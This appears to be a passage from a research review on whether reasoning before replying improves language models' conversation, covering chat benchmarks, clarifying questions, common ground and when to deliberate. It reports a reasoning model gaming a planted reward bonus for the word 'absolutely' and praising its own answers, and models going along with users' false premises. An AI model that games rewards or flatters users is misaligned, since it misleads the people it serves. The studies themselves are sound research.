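| Li and colleagues (the 2025 survey) | Language models without trained reasoning | Reasoning models |
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | A network that predicts text | A second network that sends it messages |
| Halimeh and colleagues | A model with reasoning off | The same model with high reasoning |
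| Roitman | Models that output a decision directly | Models that generate text token by token |
| *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* | Associations learned from text | Explicit, symbolic knowledge |
| *Beyond Confidence* | Tasks that need recall | Tasks that need several steps of reasoning |

A result about "System 2" in one row may therefore not apply to another. The labels can even conflict within a single comparison. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) treats models without trained reasoning as System 1 and reasoning models as System 2, and tests how well both understand what other people think. A System 1 model could outperform the System 2 models when given a simple instruction to reason step by step. But that model was also writing out its reasoning, so by mechanism alone it would count as System 2.

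## What reasoning before replying does for conversation today

A reasoning model writes a step between the conversation and the reply, whichever system it belongs to. If chatbots gave dull replies in 2022 because they lacked such a step, as Zhou and colleagues argued, models that have one should now converse better than models that don't. The most useful evidence comes from pairs of models that are alike except that one of them reasons first. Comparing a chatbot from 2022 with one from 2026 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in size, data and training.

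### Training models to reason before they chat

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained several such pairs by combining two existing methods. DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason because simple rules could check its final answers, but no rule can check a meal plan or a draft email. A reward model, the kind of network that Ouyang and colleagues trained on people's rankings, can score a reply to any request, but developers had mostly used it for models that answer directly. Bhaskar and colleagues had a model write reasoning *z* and then a reply *y* to each request *x*, and trained it to make this quantity as large as possible:

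$$J = \sum_{x} q(x) \sum_{z,\,y} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)\; r(x, y)$$

Here *q*(*x*) is the share of training requests that are *x*, *p* is the probability the model gives to its reasoning and reply, and *r* is the reward model's score. *J* is the average score over all requests and all the ways the model might respond to them. The score depends on the request and the reply but not on the reasoning, *z*, so reasoning raises the score only by leading to a better reply. The formula has no term that directly rewards thinking about the user.

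The researchers used small open Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In most runs, they first trained a model to imitate about 6,000 examples of reasoning and replies written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from a reward model on about 7,500 requests that people had sent to a real chatbot. For every reasoning model, they trained a second model on the same replies with the reasoning deleted, then used the same requests and reward model. The table gives each model's average on three chat benchmarks.

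| Starting model | Twin without reasoning | Model with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base version, no imitation stage | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base version, no imitation stage | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Reasoning raised scores by 3 to 8 points in all six pairs of models, but the models had to learn how to use it. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave the untrained base models a template for thinking before replying, Llama's average fell from −28.4 to −28.7 and Qwen's from −19.8 to −20.8. (Averages can be negative because one benchmark's scale starts at −100.) Four models were trained to imitate Gemini's reasoning, and that alone put three of them 4 to 7 points ahead of their counterparts without reasoning. The fourth, Llama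 Instruct, scored 19.4 at that stage against its counterpart's 18.5, and gained clearly only after reinforcement learning.

Models that learned to reason on mathematics have not shown the same benefit in chat. Bhaskar and colleagues tested four of them on WildBench, one of the three benchmarks, and all four scored below the ordinary Instruct model of the same family, which answers directly. The lowest, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored −29.8, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.2. The models also differ in other parts of their training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. Still, if training on mathematics had given them a general ability to deliberate, they should have done better.

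Reinforcement learning also affected the scores more than reasoning did, and the choice of reward model mattered even more. Reinforcement learning raised the direct Llama Instruct twin from 18.5 to 35.8 without any written reasoning, about twice the further gain from reasoning. With a weaker reward model, the model built from base Llama reached only 14.8 with reasoning, less than half of its direct twin's score with the better reward model. A developer in 2022 could therefore have improved replies a good deal by changing what training rewarded, without adding a step at inference.

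### What the chat scores measure

WildBench contains 1,024 requests from real users. A judge model compares each reply with one from GPT-4, using a checklist written for that request, and scores it from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). AlpacaEval 2 uses 805 requests and measures how often a judge model prefers the reply over one from an older GPT-4, adjusted for length. ArenaHard has 500 difficult requests, many of them about mathematics or programming.

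"Chat" in these benchmarks therefore mostly means getting a task done through a chat window, such as outlining an essay. A model could get much better at such tasks and still answer "That is good" to the nurse who describes phoning a forgetful patient every day and wants some sign that the listener has followed the story.

Bhaskar and colleagues used another model to compare the Llama Instruct model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. Before, it tended to plan a reply section by section and follow a checklist. Afterward, it first listed the user's constraints and the subtopics, grouped them into themes, and only then planned the details, often going back to revise an earlier part. For a thread of tweets, it listed the user's requirements, planned the order of the tweets and checked the plan against the list. This planning, which resembles how a careful writer prepares a text,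 probably explains the higher scores, but it involves little of the inference about a speaker that Zhou and colleagues had in mind.

Because the judges are models, Bhaskar and colleagues also had people rank replies to 50 of the requests without knowing which model wrote them. The reasoning model beat its counterpart 62 percent of the time. This agrees with the benchmarks, but with so few requests the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the ranking would be weak evidence on its own.

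Models that reason can also get better at raising their reward-model scores in ways that don't help the user. In one experiment, the researchers added a bonus for any reply containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96 percent of the reasoning model's replies contained it, against 19 percent of the direct model's, though the direct model caught up by step 100. In ordinary training, the reasoning model added fewer bullet points than the direct model but praised its own answers more. The share of replies ending with an offer to say more about something rose by 23 percentage points in the reasoning model and 18 in the direct model. Such an offer resembles a grounding act because it is a question to the user, but it doesn't check whether the model has understood anything.

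### Naming what a user wants

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original complaint by testing whether reasoning helps a model understand the person it is talking to. In its benchmark, EYT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro played users who each had a personality, a mood and a goal, and talked with the model under test for up to ten turns. After each user message, the tested model had to pick labels for what the user was openly asking, what the user wanted without saying so, and what the user felt, and then write its reply. At the end, Gemini judged the replies and decided whether the user had reached the goal.

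Gong and colleagues ran two versions of Google's open Gemma 4 model with reasoning off and on. The results below come from 100 conversations for each setting, with personalities drawn from long interactions between real users and assistants.

| | Gemma-4-31B, off | Gemma-4-31B, on | Gemma-4-26B, off | Gemma-4-26B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated intent labeled correctly | 30% | 77% | 28% | 78% |
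| Emotion labeled correctly | 14% | 72% | 14% | 73% |
| User reached the goal | 85% | 90% | 73% | 76% |
| Empathy (out of 100) | 69.5 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 70.5 |
| Naturalness (out of 100) | 88.7 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 89.1 |

With reasoning, the larger model's accuracy on unstated intent rose from 0.30 to 0.77. Inferring what speakers feel and want is very near the step that Zhou and colleagues found missing, and here written reasoning supplied it. The replies hardly changed. Gong and colleagues write that ratings moved by at most 0.10 on their original five-point scale. That is roughly right for the larger model, whose ratings fell slightly, but the smaller model's empathy rating rose by 0.19. The gains in reaching the goal are small enough to be due to chance.

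One reason may be that Gong and colleagues asked for the labels in a separate prompt, so that the labeling task would not influence the reply. Even when a model had identified a user's unstated wish, that label wasn't in its context when it wrote the reply. The model could have inferred the wish again in its reasoning, but the test doesn't show whether it did, or whether the reply used that inference.

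Results from other models suggest that labeling an intent and acting on it are quite separate. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite labeled only 8 percent of the unstated intents correctly, fewer than random guessing among the eight possible labels would, yet 89 percent of its users reached their goals. GPT-5.5 labeled 48 percent correctly, and 53 percent of its users reached their goals. The below-chance score also suggests that some models may have had trouble with the labeling task itself. Gemini played the users, and the intents it assigned them counted as the correct labels, so a model could score well by interpreting people as Gemini does.

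The gain also depends on the personalities. With a second set, made from structured profiles listing facts such as age and occupation, reasoning raised accuracy on unstated intent by only 0.08 in the larger model and 0.20 in the smaller. Gong and colleagues suspect that these profiles revealed the intent, which would leave less for the models to work out by reasoning.

### Reasoning in simulated therapy

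Therapy is a natural place to test whether reasoning helps, because therapists have to understand what patients feel. In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) expected reasoning to help a model do this. The study used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a form of therapy that aims to change how patients relate to difficult thoughts rather than remove them. Tahir trained some versions to imitate 50 invented transcripts and others with ORPO, a method that teaches a model to favor better replies over worse ones. Each version had a counterpart without reasoning, and each held 150 sessions with patients played by GPT-5-mini, which never saw the reasoning. A judge model trained on human ratings scored how well each session followed the therapy and how much empathy it showed.

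| Training | Therapy score, direct | Therapy score, with reasoning | Empathy, direct | Empathy, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.3 | 26.9 | 5.45 | 5.29 |
| Imitation | 22.1 | 24.8 | 4.72 | 5.07 |
| ORPO | 29.5 | 29.6 | 5.76 | 5.68 |

Reasoning made a statistically significant difference only for the models trained by imitation, and those models were still worse than the original model. A model that replied without reasoning first got the best empathy score. Tahir suggests that reasoning helps models that have only copied what therapists say, while ORPO teaches models the process of therapy well enough that they don't need this help.

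By contrast, Bhaskar and colleagues' models still benefited from reasoning after reinforcement learning, and the two Instruct models benefited more than they had after imitation alone. The difference in training methods may matter. Their models tried out their own reasoning thousands of times and learned which attempts led to better replies, whereas ORPO works from ready-made examples. Tahir considered a method more like theirs but dropped it after training repeatedly failed. Tahir's study used one small model, artificial patients and an artificial judge, so it provides little evidence about therapy for real people, but it does show that a model can become more empathetic, by this measure, without writing any reasoning.

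### From presuming common ground to checking it

A listener who is unsure what a speaker means can infer it or ask. Zhou and colleagues concentrated on inference, but two people in the medicine example replied to the nurse with questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had models supply turns in conversations from several collections. They then compared how often models and people used grounding acts, such as asking what someone meant or acknowledging what they had said. The models used these acts much less often and wrote as if they already shared the speaker's assumptions.

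Shaikh and colleagues found that models used 77.5 percent fewer grounding acts than people, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025). If people used a grounding act in 20 of 100 turns, the models would have done so in four or five. Shaikh and colleagues also found that training on preference data made grounding acts rarer. A likely reason is that raters who compare single replies prefer an answer over a question, since they won't take part in the next turn.

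Those models dated from 2023, before reasoning models existed. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) reported a similar imbalance in records of real use. People were three times as likely as models to clarify something and 16 times as likely to make a follow-up request. Their roles explain part of this, since a user who wants something has more reason to follow up than the assistant who supplies it. But most leading models also did poorly on about 1,800 tasks, drawn from similar records, that required judging when to ask.

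### Questions that assume something false

Sometimes a speaker assumes something that isn't true. If Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is, a helpful answer is that France has no king. Any number she gives would leave Peter thinking that they both believe there is one. The whale question in the tests by Hagendorff and colleagues also rested on a false assumption, but Lachenmaier and colleagues chose a subject where the mistake could do more harm, the official positions of German parties on 38 issues in the 2024 European election. They asked directly whether a party held a certain position, and they also asked loaded questions that assumed the wrong position. For example, they asked whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports.

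The researchers put 882 loaded questions to each of three models, three times each, and people classified the answers.

| Model | Went along with the falsehood | Unclear | Rejected it | Direct questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 61.6% |

Missing knowledge explains some of these failures. To separate out those cases, Lachenmaier and colleagues identified the facts on which a model had answered all six direct questions correctly. On those facts, GPT-4o still rejected the falsehood in all three attempts only 53 percent of the time. It seems to have had the knowledge but not used it to correct the user.

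A possible reason appears in the results for direct questions, where GPT-4o was right 89.5 percent of the time when the correct answer was yes, but only 63.6 percent when it was no. The researchers compare this to how people avoid contradicting each other to spare embarrassment. A model might pick up that habit from human conversation, and preference training could strengthen it.

None of these three models reasons before it replies, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning would help. It might, since GPT-3 handled false assumptions much better when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to look for them. But a model that avoids disagreement because training rewarded agreement could work out the truth and still not correct the user.

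### More reasoning without more questions

Later studies compare models with and without reasoning on the other kind of grounding act, the clarifying question. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) uses programming requests that leave out something important. A model may ask the user questions before writing the program, and researchers compare the number it asks with the number the task requires. Nearly all the models asked too few. Reasoning improved the programs but didn't lead to more questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer with reasoning on. The paper attributes this to models settling on an interpretation first and then reasoning within it. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions than others but often missed the important gap, so asking more would not always have helped.

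This result complicates the idea that inference leads to common ground. A model that reasons well can fill a gap with a plausible guess, and the better its guesses, the less it needs to ask. This saves the user time if the guess is right, but otherwise the user gets a carefully built program for the wrong purpose.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognize an ambiguous question but rarely act on it. When they could reply freely, 80 to 95 percent of their responses gave an answer without a clarifying question or refusal. Claude models asked clarifying questions most often. In Stanovich's terms, this looks more like a failure of the reflective mind than of the algorithmic mind, because the models have the ability but usually don't use it.

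A model can also ask good questions without reasoning first. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores whole conversations by whether a model asks useful questions and stops at the right time. Regret is the reward a model loses compared with making the best possible choices. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, did better than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro. Llama 4 Scout usually worked out what the user meant but took too many turns to do so.

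### What clarifying questions do to the user

Assistants have begun to ask more questions, which has a drawback that counting grounding acts doesn't reveal. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement written in the instructions. For example, a person who needed a lock installed within a week might say they preferred to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

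| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |

When the assistant asked questions, people felt better understood, were more satisfied, and requested fewer changes to suit their preferences. But they also checked less, and accepted more faulty recommendations as well as more sound ones. The effect was strongest when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about. People accepted those recommendations 60 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent when the fault concerned something else.

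Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make that part of the task feel settled, as it usually would between people. Or people may check a recommendation less closely when it visibly follows their wishes. The experiment can't separate the two, because the assistant always used the answers it received. In either case, the user overestimated their common ground with the assistant, which had used the preference but no longer accounted for the deadline.

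### Agreements that don't last

Conversation partners also have to maintain common ground from one turn to the next. In classic experiments, pairs of people who repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to each other settle on short names for them and need fewer words each time. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) adapted this design for people working with GPT-4.1 in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*. One partner saw a pattern of four pieces and had to guide the other, who chose from 24 similar-looking pieces. Each of the 40 participants solved a practice puzzle and then four more that used the same pieces in new arrangements. In half the pairs, the guide could see the other partner's progress.

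Pairs with a shared view solved more puzzles than pairs without one, but neither group improved with practice. People used brief descriptions such as "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept repeating full ones such as "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern". Some people adapted to the model by using the identification numbers it had introduced. GPT-4.1 also didn't retain corrections. One participant told it to turn a striped piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. When another participant asked whether a move was right, the model replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next step.

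Poelitz and colleagues stress that they tested one model with one set of instructions, and they compared the results with earlier studies of human pairs, not with pairs doing the same task. The same model, GPT-4.1, did very well at clarifying ambiguous questions, so asking a good question and keeping track of what two partners have settled are evidently different skills.

The second skill matters more once an assistant can act for its user. Suppose an assistant proposes to decline all future sales pitches, and the user changes the subject. Weeks later a pitch arrives. The assistant should decline it only if the user had agreed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, wrote 160 such scenarios and set them in conversation histories covering several months. In one version of each history the user accepted the proposal, and in another the user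 ignored it. The main score counts a pair of histories only if the agent gets both right:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, b_i$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs, *a*ᵢ is 1 if the agent acts where the user had accepted, and *b*ᵢ is 1 if it asks first where the user had not. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent that always asks or always acts is right half the time but scores zero.

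Across four models and several memory systems, no score exceeded 0.23. Chen and colleagues then tested a DeepSeek model with and without reasoning, and varied the information it had about earlier conversations.

| What the model received | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| The proposals alone | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| The proposals, each marked as accepted or not | 0.43 | 0.73 |

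Reasoning helped a great deal when someone had already recorded what the user accepted. It helped much less when the model had to find this out from the conversation, even though the full history contained everything it needed. The evidence was available in 71 percent of the analyzed errors made with the full history.

Stored memories can make this problem worse. Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept some of the ignored proposals in memory and recorded 86 to 100 percent of those as confirmed information or facts about the user. They treated the assistant's suggestions as the user's instructions or, in İnan and colleagues' terms, recorded uptake of what had only been presented.

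Chen and colleagues' remedy was to make the agent consult a separate list of every proposal before doing anything important. The list recorded who made each proposal, whether the user accepted it and where it applied. When the DeepSeek model had the full history, adding the list raised its score from 0.06 to 0.56 without retraining, a much larger gain than reasoning had brought. Real conversations will be harder, because agents treated proposals that users ignored much like those they accepted implicitly. In a sample of chatbot records, users ignored about 24 percent of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41 percent only implicitly.

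### Where reasoning helps and where it doesn't

Reasoning before replying mostly reduces faults that a model can fix using only the text it already has. With suitable training, the model plans better answers to requests, and it can identify a user's unstated wish when asked. The evidence that reasoning first makes replies warmer or more natural is weak and mixed. None of these studies repeats the 2022 test, which asked people whether replies to a friend's story were specific and interesting.

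Presumed agreement is more persistent because common ground depends on the other person. A model's inference about the nurse, however good, remains a guess until the nurse confirms it. Reasoning could lead the model to ask, but so far it has mostly helped models proceed without asking. GPT-4.1's skill at clarification and the success of a simple list of agreements suggest that what training rewards and what the surrounding software records matter more here than whether the model deliberates.

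## Deciding when to deliberate

GPT-4o often had the facts it needed to reject a loaded question but didn't use them. Many people who answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem could likewise find the right price if they checked. Before people or models can use what they know to correct a first answer, they need some sign that it may be wrong. In the default-interventionist account, people correct a default answer only when they have some reason to question it. It is unclear how they could notice that reason without first doing the deliberation it is supposed to start.

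### How doubt starts deliberation

De Neys argues that older theories never explained how people decide when to deliberate. The usual account is that System 2 monitors System 1's answers and intervenes when it detects a conflict. But to notice that "10 cents" conflicts with "5 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, a person must already have worked out the 5 cents, so System 2 would have to be running before anything had activated it.

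Psychologists have proposed several explanations for when people deliberate. One is that System 2 always runs a light check. If that check can produce "5 cents", then finding the answer never took much effort, and if it can't, the check has nothing to compare with "10 cents". Another is that a third system compares the other two, but it also has to wait for System 2's answer. Sloman's parallel theory needs no switch because both kinds of thinking always run, but this means people work hard on even the easiest problems. A final option is that people switch only when someone tells them to. De Neys finds this coherent but incomplete, since some people correct themselves without help.

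De Neys traces the trouble to exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce the logical answer. Without that assumption, both "10 cents" and "5 cents" can come to mind intuitively, and the conflict between them can start deliberation. Each answer has a strength between 0 and 1, which depends mainly on how much practice has tied it to that kind of problem. If the two strengths are *I*₁ and *I*₂, the person's uncertainty is

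$$U = 1 - |I_1 - I_2|$$

Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold. The strengths in this table are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| What comes to mind | Strengths | Uncertainty | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong answer and a weak rival | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Two answers of similar strength | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.9 | Yes |
| One weak answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | Yes |

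The first row describes someone who says "10 cents" but slightly doubts it. This would explain why people who give the tempting answer are often slower and less confident than usual but still don't correct it.

Low uncertainty can also end deliberation. Suppose the person in the second row holds "10 cents" at a strength of 0.7 and "5 cents" at 0.6, then checks the sum. The total comes to $1.20, so "10 cents" drops to 0.1 and "5 cents" rises to 0.9. Uncertainty is now 0.2, and the person stops. Deliberation can also increase uncertainty. If a wrong answer is slightly stronger than its rival, and the person looks for a reason to believe it but finds none, its strength falls closer to the rival's and uncertainty rises.

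This model avoids the circle, but under it people get no warning of an error when the right answer has never become intuitive for them and the wrong one feels strong. De Neys treats the formula as provisional. It gives two faint hunches of 0.1 the same uncertainty as two firm convictions of 0.9, although the second conflict seems to deserve more deliberation. Multiplying *U* by both strengths might fix this, since it gives 0.01 for the hunches and 0.81 for the convictions. But the result is then zero when nothing comes to mind, a case in which the original model calls for deliberation. Experiments would be needed to choose between the versions.

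### Checking every sentence

Engineers can avoid having to decide when a system should deliberate by making it check every output. *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Nye, Tessler and colleagues, 2021) uses GPT-3 as System 1 and a small program as System 2. GPT-3 reads an unfinished story and proposes the next sentence. Given a second prompt, it translates that sentence into a command the program can read. The program keeps a record of where each person is and who is holding what. If the sentence contradicts the record, the program rejects it and GPT-3 proposes another.

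For example, if a story says that Daniel goes to the garden, Mary travels to the office, and Daniel grabs the apple, the next sentence could be "Daniel went to the patio" but not "Mary dropped the apple there", because Daniel has the apple.

In 50 stories of this kind, the program rejected 53.1 percent of the proposed sentences, and every story needed at least one replacement. Nye and colleagues also used the record to answer 200 questions about where objects were. GPT-3 answered 29 percent correctly by itself. When GPT-3 only translated the sentences and the program looked up the answers, accuracy was 100 percent. Accuracy was only 32.5 percent when a neural network replaced the program and judged whether an answer followed from the story, so the improvement came from the explicit record.

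The checks cost time on every sentence. At that rejection rate, GPT-3 has to propose an average of

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.531} \approx 2.1$$

sentences for each one the program accepts. Since GPT-3 also translates every proposal, the system makes about four calls to the model per sentence instead of one.

The program can find a fault without having its own answer, just as a person can reject "10 cents" by adding up the prices before knowing the right answer. But it catches only violations of rules someone has written for it, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. A checker of this kind would help with contradictions in a conversation but not with the dull replies that Zhou and colleagues complained about, because a reply like "That's nice" breaks no such rule.

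### Replying while the slow part works

In a conversation, a long pause can be worse than a slightly weaker reply. Some designers therefore have one model talk while another does the slower work. In *Prepared Mind, Fast Response*, Gan, Liang and Li (2025) describe the Talker-Reasoner design of 2024, in which a light "talker" handles the immediate exchange and a heavier "reasoner" works on complex problems. They object that when a reply depends on outside knowledge, the user still has to wait for the search to finish.

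The PMFR system never makes the user wait for a search. An evaluator reads the user's question, the conversation so far and a store of collected knowledge, and judges whether the store is enough to answer the question. If it is, a model with 4 billion parameters answers. If it isn't, the small model keeps the conversation going, for instance by confirming what the user wants. Meanwhile, a model with 235 billion parameters searches for information, reasons about what it finds and adds a summary to the store for later turns.

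Gan and colleagues tested PMFR on 205 conversations that often change topic. A judge model scored each answer for correctness and each whole conversation for consistency, which included recalling earlier turns and avoiding contradictions. The last column gives the delay that only the slowest 5 percent of replies exceeded.

| System | Correctness | Consistency | Average delay | Slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
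| Small model, direct reply | 0.481 | 0.595 | 1.2 s | 1.8 s |
| Small model, written reasoning | 0.511 | 0.653 | 8.7 s | 20.1 s |
| Large model, reasons and searches first | 0.620 | 0.845 | 23.4 s | 49.4 s |
| PMFR | 0.613 | 0.645 | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |

PMFR was almost as correct as the large model and about 21 times as fast. It was much less consistent, probably because the small model still wrote every reply, and consistency matters a lot in conversation. Written reasoning alone raised the small model's correctness by only 0.03 and added more than seven seconds to each reply.

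The test also included a ten-second pause between turns, to imitate a user who stops to think. The slow model could work during the pause, so a faster exchange would leave it less time to prepare. When a user raises a new subject, the slow model has only begun to look for relevant knowledge, so the first reply can't include it. Gan and colleagues don't report separate scores for those replies.

### A switch that learns from experience

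PMFR decides when to search by checking whether it has enough knowledge. *DyBBT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) bases the decision on how familiar the situation is and how confident the fast part is. The system helps users with tasks such as booking a film ticket or a taxi. At each turn it summarizes the conversation in three numbers: how far it has progressed, how uncertain the user's wishes are, and how much the remaining details depend on each other.

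The fast part is a language model trained to choose the next action, such as asking for a date, and to state its confidence. The slow part uses the same underlying model without that training. It writes three possible sequences of actions, rates each by how many of the necessary details it would fill in, and takes the first action of the best one. The system uses the slow part if either of these conditions holds:

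$$n < \tau\sqrt{\log T} \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \kappa$$

Here *n* is how many times the system has met a similar situation, *T* is the total number of training steps, and *p* is the fast part's confidence. The designers set τ and κ. For example, if *T* were 10,000 and τ were 5, the slow part would handle a kind of situation until it had come up about 15 times.

Both conditions resemble cases in De Neys's model. A new situation is like a problem for which no answer comes to mind, and low confidence is like a single weak intuition. The same danger also remains, because a confident mistake in a familiar situation meets neither condition. The developers add a counterpart to practice by training the fast part on the slow part's good decisions, so the system should need slow reasoning less often.

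With an 8-billion-parameter model, DyBBT completed 89.5 percent of film bookings in an average of 15.1 turns. EIERL, an earlier method that evolves a population of competing strategies, completed 85.5 percent in 16.7 turns. DyBBT also led by about four percentage points on restaurants and taxis. But versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did worse than EIERL on all three tasks, so the switch alone doesn't explain the lead. Fewer turns don't guarantee shorter waits, because the slow part writes several plans before it acts.

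### Effort settings in current models

Leading models can now each give both fast and slow replies, and developers who build on them can choose how much effort they make. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. It recommends "none" for tasks such as voice and classification where speed is critical, "low" for customer support and chat assistants, and "medium" or more for work such as programming and research. Many spoken assistants may therefore still reply without written reasoning, and ordinary chat assistants with only a little.

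Developers can no longer switch reasoning off in several of the most capable models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the "none" setting. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 also reject requests to disable thinking. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, accepts them except at the two highest effort levels. Developers can remove Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning before a reply, but the model still writes short progress updates between tool calls.

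A model whose thinking can't be disabled may still reply without thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a model that decides for each request whether to think and how much, so it may skip thinking when a request is simple. Effort settings make thinking more or less likely and change its depth. OpenAI's models also use fewer reasoning tokens on simpler tasks.

The model has to decide whether to deliberate before it writes any reasoning about the request, so it must base the decision on what its layers compute from the conversation. That fits De Neys's argument that the switch to deliberation must itself be intuitive. But the developers' documentation doesn't explain what in a request triggers deliberation, so the resemblance may be limited to this point.

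Users can only partly influence the decision. Developers can add "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message, but Anthropic found that this did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. For users who dislike waiting, OpenAI suggests having a model write a short opening before it reasons further, much as PMFR keeps the conversation going during a search.

### Reasoning that continues when switched off

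Turning off a model's reasoning mode removes the separate text before the reply, but the model can still reason in the reply itself. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions, and mathematics problems without answer options, then looked at any text the model wrote before its final answer.

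Some of that text, such as "Let me think about this" or a restatement of the question, is harmless because it contains no reasoning. The researchers therefore measured whether the model gave only an answer, how closely any other text related to the question, and whether that text contained a real step of inference, such as a calculation. A judge model made the last decision, and five human annotators agreed with it 98.8 percent of the time on average.

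The table shows how often the replies contained a step of inference.

| Instruction | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Open mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mode off or at its minimum | 5.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| The same, and told to answer without any reasoning | 0.1% | 5.4% | 62.0% |

With its thinking disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote out some inference in 99.9 percent of its answers to open-ended questions, meaning those that require a model to produce a number or an expression itself. The study did not test open conversation.

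Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of questions in three formats for one model, Qwen3-32B, to separate the effect of the answer format from that of the subject. One question asks for the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. The model can calculate the area, choose it from four options, or say whether 50 is correct. Its answers contained inference for 90 percent of open questions, 87 percent of multiple-choice questions and 37 percent of yes-or-no questions. A proposed answer evidently makes it easier for the model to reply at once.

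Suppressing the reasoning also made answers worse. Strict instructions lowered average accuracy on open mathematics by about 15 percentage points in the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled, but hardly changed it on yes-or-no questions. When the researchers began four models' replies with "The answer is" and scored the first answer that followed, accuracy on open mathematics fell from 84 to 33 percent. The written steps therefore improved accuracy on these problems, although the researchers make no claim about reasoning inside the network.

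### Two ways to obtain a direct answer

If a model reasons even when asked not to, comparing its answers with and without reasoning will underestimate the effect of reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* by obtaining direct answers in two ways. For a requested answer, they asked the model for only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the beginning of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens. In both cases, they calculated the gain from reasoning by subtracting the accuracy of the direct answers from the accuracy with step-by-step reasoning.

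The most accurate of the 36 models tested was Qwen4-Max, run with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning improved its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The gain over requested answers was smaller because 79 percent of them ran past 16 tokens. A judge model found at least one step of reasoning in all 80 of the long Qwen4-Max answers it checked from the wider study.

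A simple formula accounts for most of the difference. If *w* is the share of requested answers that are long, *C* the accuracy with reasoning and *F* the accuracy of forced answers, then the gain over requested answers should be about

$$(1-w)(C-F) = 0.21 \times 16.0 \approx 3.4$$

points, close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured. The formula assumes that long answers are as accurate as reasoned ones and short answers are as accurate as forced ones. It worked less well on other tests, and it failed on questions about Wikipedia passages, where an answer could be long simply because it was a long name.

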